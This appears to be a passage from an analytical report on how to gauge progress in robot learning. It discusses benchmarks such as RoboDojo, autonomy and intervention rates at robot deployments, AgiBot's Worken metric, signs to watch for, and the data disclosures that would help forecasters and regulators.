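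RoboDojo also has 42 simulated tasks. The best success rate on these rose from 8.8 percent in early July to about 18 percent by November, compared with 76 percent for human experts. This is fast progress, but the policies are fragile. Changing the lighting, clutter and objects cut the July leader's score from 22 points out of 100 to less than 2.

Simulated scores also depend heavily on the tasks chosen. For example, the model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* succeeded about four times as often on the kitchen chores of RoboCasa365 as on RoboDojo. Simulated tests can still help developers compare policies, since NVIDIA says the ranking from its own test closely matches one based on real robots.

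Some real-robot tests have weaknesses of their own. In *RoboArena* (2025), volunteers at different sites compare pairs of policies. According to itcanthink's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some volunteer teams often left their comparisons unfinished, and the ranking now flags policies with few results. Most of the researchers behind another test, *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), work for the robotics company Dexmal.

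Arkhangelskiy (2026) points out in *PhAIL* that developers usually test a policy 25 times or fewer, which is too few to tell apart policies of similar quality. If a robot succeeds 20 times out of 25, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 59 to 93 percent.

Arkhangelskiy's company, Positronic Robotics, runs a picking test that measures what a warehouse manager would want to know, such as units per hour and time between failures. The company records and publishes every run, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Its presentation *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026) gives April results for four openly released models. The best worked at 5 percent of human speed and needed a person's help about every four minutes.

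In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) examined public evidence on 14 tasks. In February, they considered only two, picking items in warehouses and inspecting things underwater, to be in full commercial use. Among household tasks, only folding laundry and tidying a bedroom had good evidence of success in new homes.

### How much help robots need in paid work

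The most useful figures from customers' sites come from two partners of Physical Intelligence, Ultra and Weave. In a post by Physical Intelligence (2026), Ultra reports that a robot packed online orders for a full shift with 96.4 percent autonomy. Weave's robot folded laundry at a San Francisco laundromat with 92 percent autonomy, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials*.

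If both companies measure autonomy as a share of working time, a person controlled Ultra's robot for about 2 minutes of each hour and Weave's for about 5. One operator could then serve at most 28 of Ultra's robots or 12 of Weave's, and fewer in practice, because several robots may need help at once. The post doesn't give the number of operators at either company, or the time people on site spend fetching materials and resetting scenes. It also leaves out how many times per hour people stepped in, so Ultra's 17 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift could be one long intervention or a hundred short ones.

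Weave's other result is closer to a sign of the transition. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to pretraining, interventions per load of laundry fell by half. Data from a working business therefore improved a general model, though only at the job the data came from. The data may also include the remote operators' corrections, which count as teleoperation.

AgiBot has reported an even faster improvement. According to China Youth Daily, its robot at a Shanghai convenience store completed 28.6 percent of its jobs on the first day and 85.7 percent after the fifth. These figures match two sevenths and six sevenths, so they may rest on very few attempts. The robot was using new software that plans long jobs and checks the results, so some of the gain may have come from better planning rather than better movements.

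In October 2026, AgiBot also introduced a measure of productive work called Worken, which AgiBot (2026) describes as a proposed framework. 第一财经 gives the formula:

Worken = active robots × autonomous working hours × output compared with a person

Ten robots that each work 100 hours at half a person's output would score 500. This is a better measure than shipments, because robots that are shipped but never used score zero. But AgiBot calculates the scores itself, and the third factor, output relative to a person's, is hard to check. Its highest score, 33,480, comes from 300 robots that entertain visitors at a theme park. That is about 112 per robot, but it's not obvious how to compare a dancing robot's output with a person's.

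The formula also leaves out the people who look after the robots. AgiBot started with one attendant per robot and now has one for every three robots, or 20 minutes of human work per robot-hour. It wants to have one for every ten by the end of the year.

### Nine signs to watch

The thresholds below are our own judgement. Early signs could appear years before the transition, while late ones would appear around the time it happens or afterwards. For signs of danger, the threshold is a warning level.

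| Sign | Kind | Latest reading | Level that would count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human work per robot-hour, including interventions and resets | Early, capability | 2 minutes at Ultra and 5 at Weave (remote control only), 20 at AgiBot | Under 1 minute | Staff may help without recording it |
| Gains from fleet data on tasks the fleet hasn't practised | Early, capability | Untested in the main fleet studies | 10 points more success in an outside test | "New" tasks may resemble old ones |
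| Robot data needed for a new task | Early, capability | 1 hour for 99% (GEN-1), but at most 12.8% with 1 hour on RoboDojo | 99% on outsiders' tasks after 1 hour of demonstrations plus the robot's own practice | If 1 hour is enough without practice, robots may need little experience |
| Success in homes and workplaces new to the robot | Early, capability | 75% on four chores (Xiaomi) | 95% on 100 tasks at sites outsiders chose | Developers can pick easy rooms |
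| How often a fleet gets a new policy | Early, danger | Weekly for Weave's home robot | Weekly, trained mostly on the fleet's own attempts | Many updates change very little |
| Hours of paid physical work per robot | Late, capability | No fleet-wide figure | 1,200 a year across a whole fleet | Repetitive work adds hours but few lessons |
| Share of training hours from autonomous experience | Late, capability | Far below half for GEN-1 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over half at several leading developers | Companies may count hours when a person was steering |
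| Serious injuries per million robot-hours | Late, danger | Very roughly 0.15, for humanoids at shows | Above 4, the rate for human drivers | Unreported accidents make the rate look lower |
| Insurance terms | Late, danger | No figure for humanoids | Insurers exclude robots that keep learning, or charge far more for them | Makers may pay for accidents themselves |

A sign can stay flat for years and then change quickly. *IronMind* (2026), by the robotics team of the Chinese carmaker XPENG, tested a humanoid on six tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions. The success rate never exceeded 11.7 percent with up to 5,000 hours of pretraining data, but it reached 55 percent with 10,000 hours. The error in predicted movements fell steadily as the data increased, so developers who track it may see a jump coming before anyone else.

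Frequent updates are a sign of danger because each one can make earlier safety tests out of date. *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Weave's folding robot gets new AI software every week. Physical Intelligence, by contrast, has released a major model about every six months. In October, it began letting customers upload data and train their own versions. This will make updates harder to count, because two customers with the same model may be running different policies.

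The injury rate will take longest to establish. By the rule of three, a fleet would need 15 million hours without a serious injury to show that its rate is below 0.2 per million hours. Insurance terms could change sooner, because insurers see claims that makers don't publish. If an insurer charged much less for a robot that had stopped learning than for one that kept learning, that would suggest it considers continued learning a real risk. A low price for both would be reassuring only if the insurer had enough claims to judge from.

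### The same success rate with different amounts of help

Suppose two companies each run 1,000 robots that do 60 tasks an hour, and both report a success rate of 99 percent. Company A has one person for every four robots, and Company B has one for every hundred.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on duty | 250 | 10 |
| Human time per robot-hour | 15 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Human time per task | 15 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
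| Human time per failed task | 25 minutes | 1 minute |

Picking up a dropped box doesn't take 25 minutes, so A's staff must spend most of their time on something else. They may be loading materials, resetting scenes or stepping in before a mistake becomes a failure. If they step in on one task in ten, the robots complete only about 90 percent of tasks on their own.

Company A's robots could still produce mostly autonomous experience. If the staff spent half their time steering, they would control each robot for 7.5 minutes an hour, and the other 87.5 percent of the recordings would count as autonomous. Company A could therefore pass our test for the transition while people still did much of the teaching. But its data could grow only as fast as its workforce, because every million robot-hours would take 250,000 hours of human work, compared with 10,000 at Company B.

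B's staff have just enough time to clear up after failures. People judged every attempt by the 96-robot fleet, but B's staff can't judge each attempt in 0.6 seconds, so software or customers have to decide what counts as a success. B's robots can learn with almost no human labour if those judgements are accurate. But if the software can't detect crushed corners, the fleet may learn to crush corners, and hardly anyone will be there to notice.

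The staffing figures alone don't prove that B has the better policy, because B may have an easier job, with cardboard that arrives flat and a conveyor that takes the boxes away. A fair comparison would require both companies to do the same job and to count a task as a failure whenever a person stepped in.

### Why shipments, funding and videos are weak evidence

Most of the humanoids that companies ship don't do physical work. AgiBot sells thousands a year, but the factory line described in the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) had eight. The 100 percent success rate reported there was for only part of the job, telling good products from faulty ones. AgiBot's president, Peng Zhihui, told reporters that making more robots doesn't mean an equal gain in real productivity.

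Funding shows what investors expect, but it doesn't show which view of robot learning is right, because a company can spend the same money on cameras for garment workers, on simulation or on a fleet of robots. A large investment in the cameras or in simulation could even delay the transition.

A video can hide failures, and it can also make a narrow skill look general. Rivière and Denain describe one in which Physical Intelligence's robot unlocks a door. The robot turns the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that lock. They also found videos whose playback speed varied, and one in which a person seemed to be controlling a robot as it watered plants. Long, uncut recordings are better evidence, especially from a customer's site, but the company still chooses which shift to show.

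### The disclosures that would help most

Three sets of figures from each large fleet would answer most of these questions:

1. The hours its robots worked and the hours kept for training, divided by whether a policy or a person chose the movements.
2. The human work per robot-hour, including remote help, resets and judging attempts, along with the success rate when nobody steps in.
3. Serious injuries and near misses, with the hours worked near people and the policy version in use at the time.

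Forecasters most need the first two sets. They could use the first, the hours kept for training, to replace the weakest guess in our estimates of when the transition will happen. The second would show whether a company could grow its fleet without hiring at the same pace. Regulators most need the third, which would let them check whether accidents rise after an update.

Companies have reasons to keep these figures private. Competitors could use staffing levels to work out what each hour of robot work costs, and a high intervention rate could put off customers. But companies could publish ratios without naming customers or releasing any recordings, and regulators could require the injury figures before allowing a fleet to work among the public.

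An outside test of each leading model would also help, and companies wouldn't have to give their models away. RoboDojo lets a developer keep the model on its own server and send commands to the test robots over the internet. Closed models can't get a verified place in the ranking this way, but their developers could still agree in advance to publish the scores, whatever they are.
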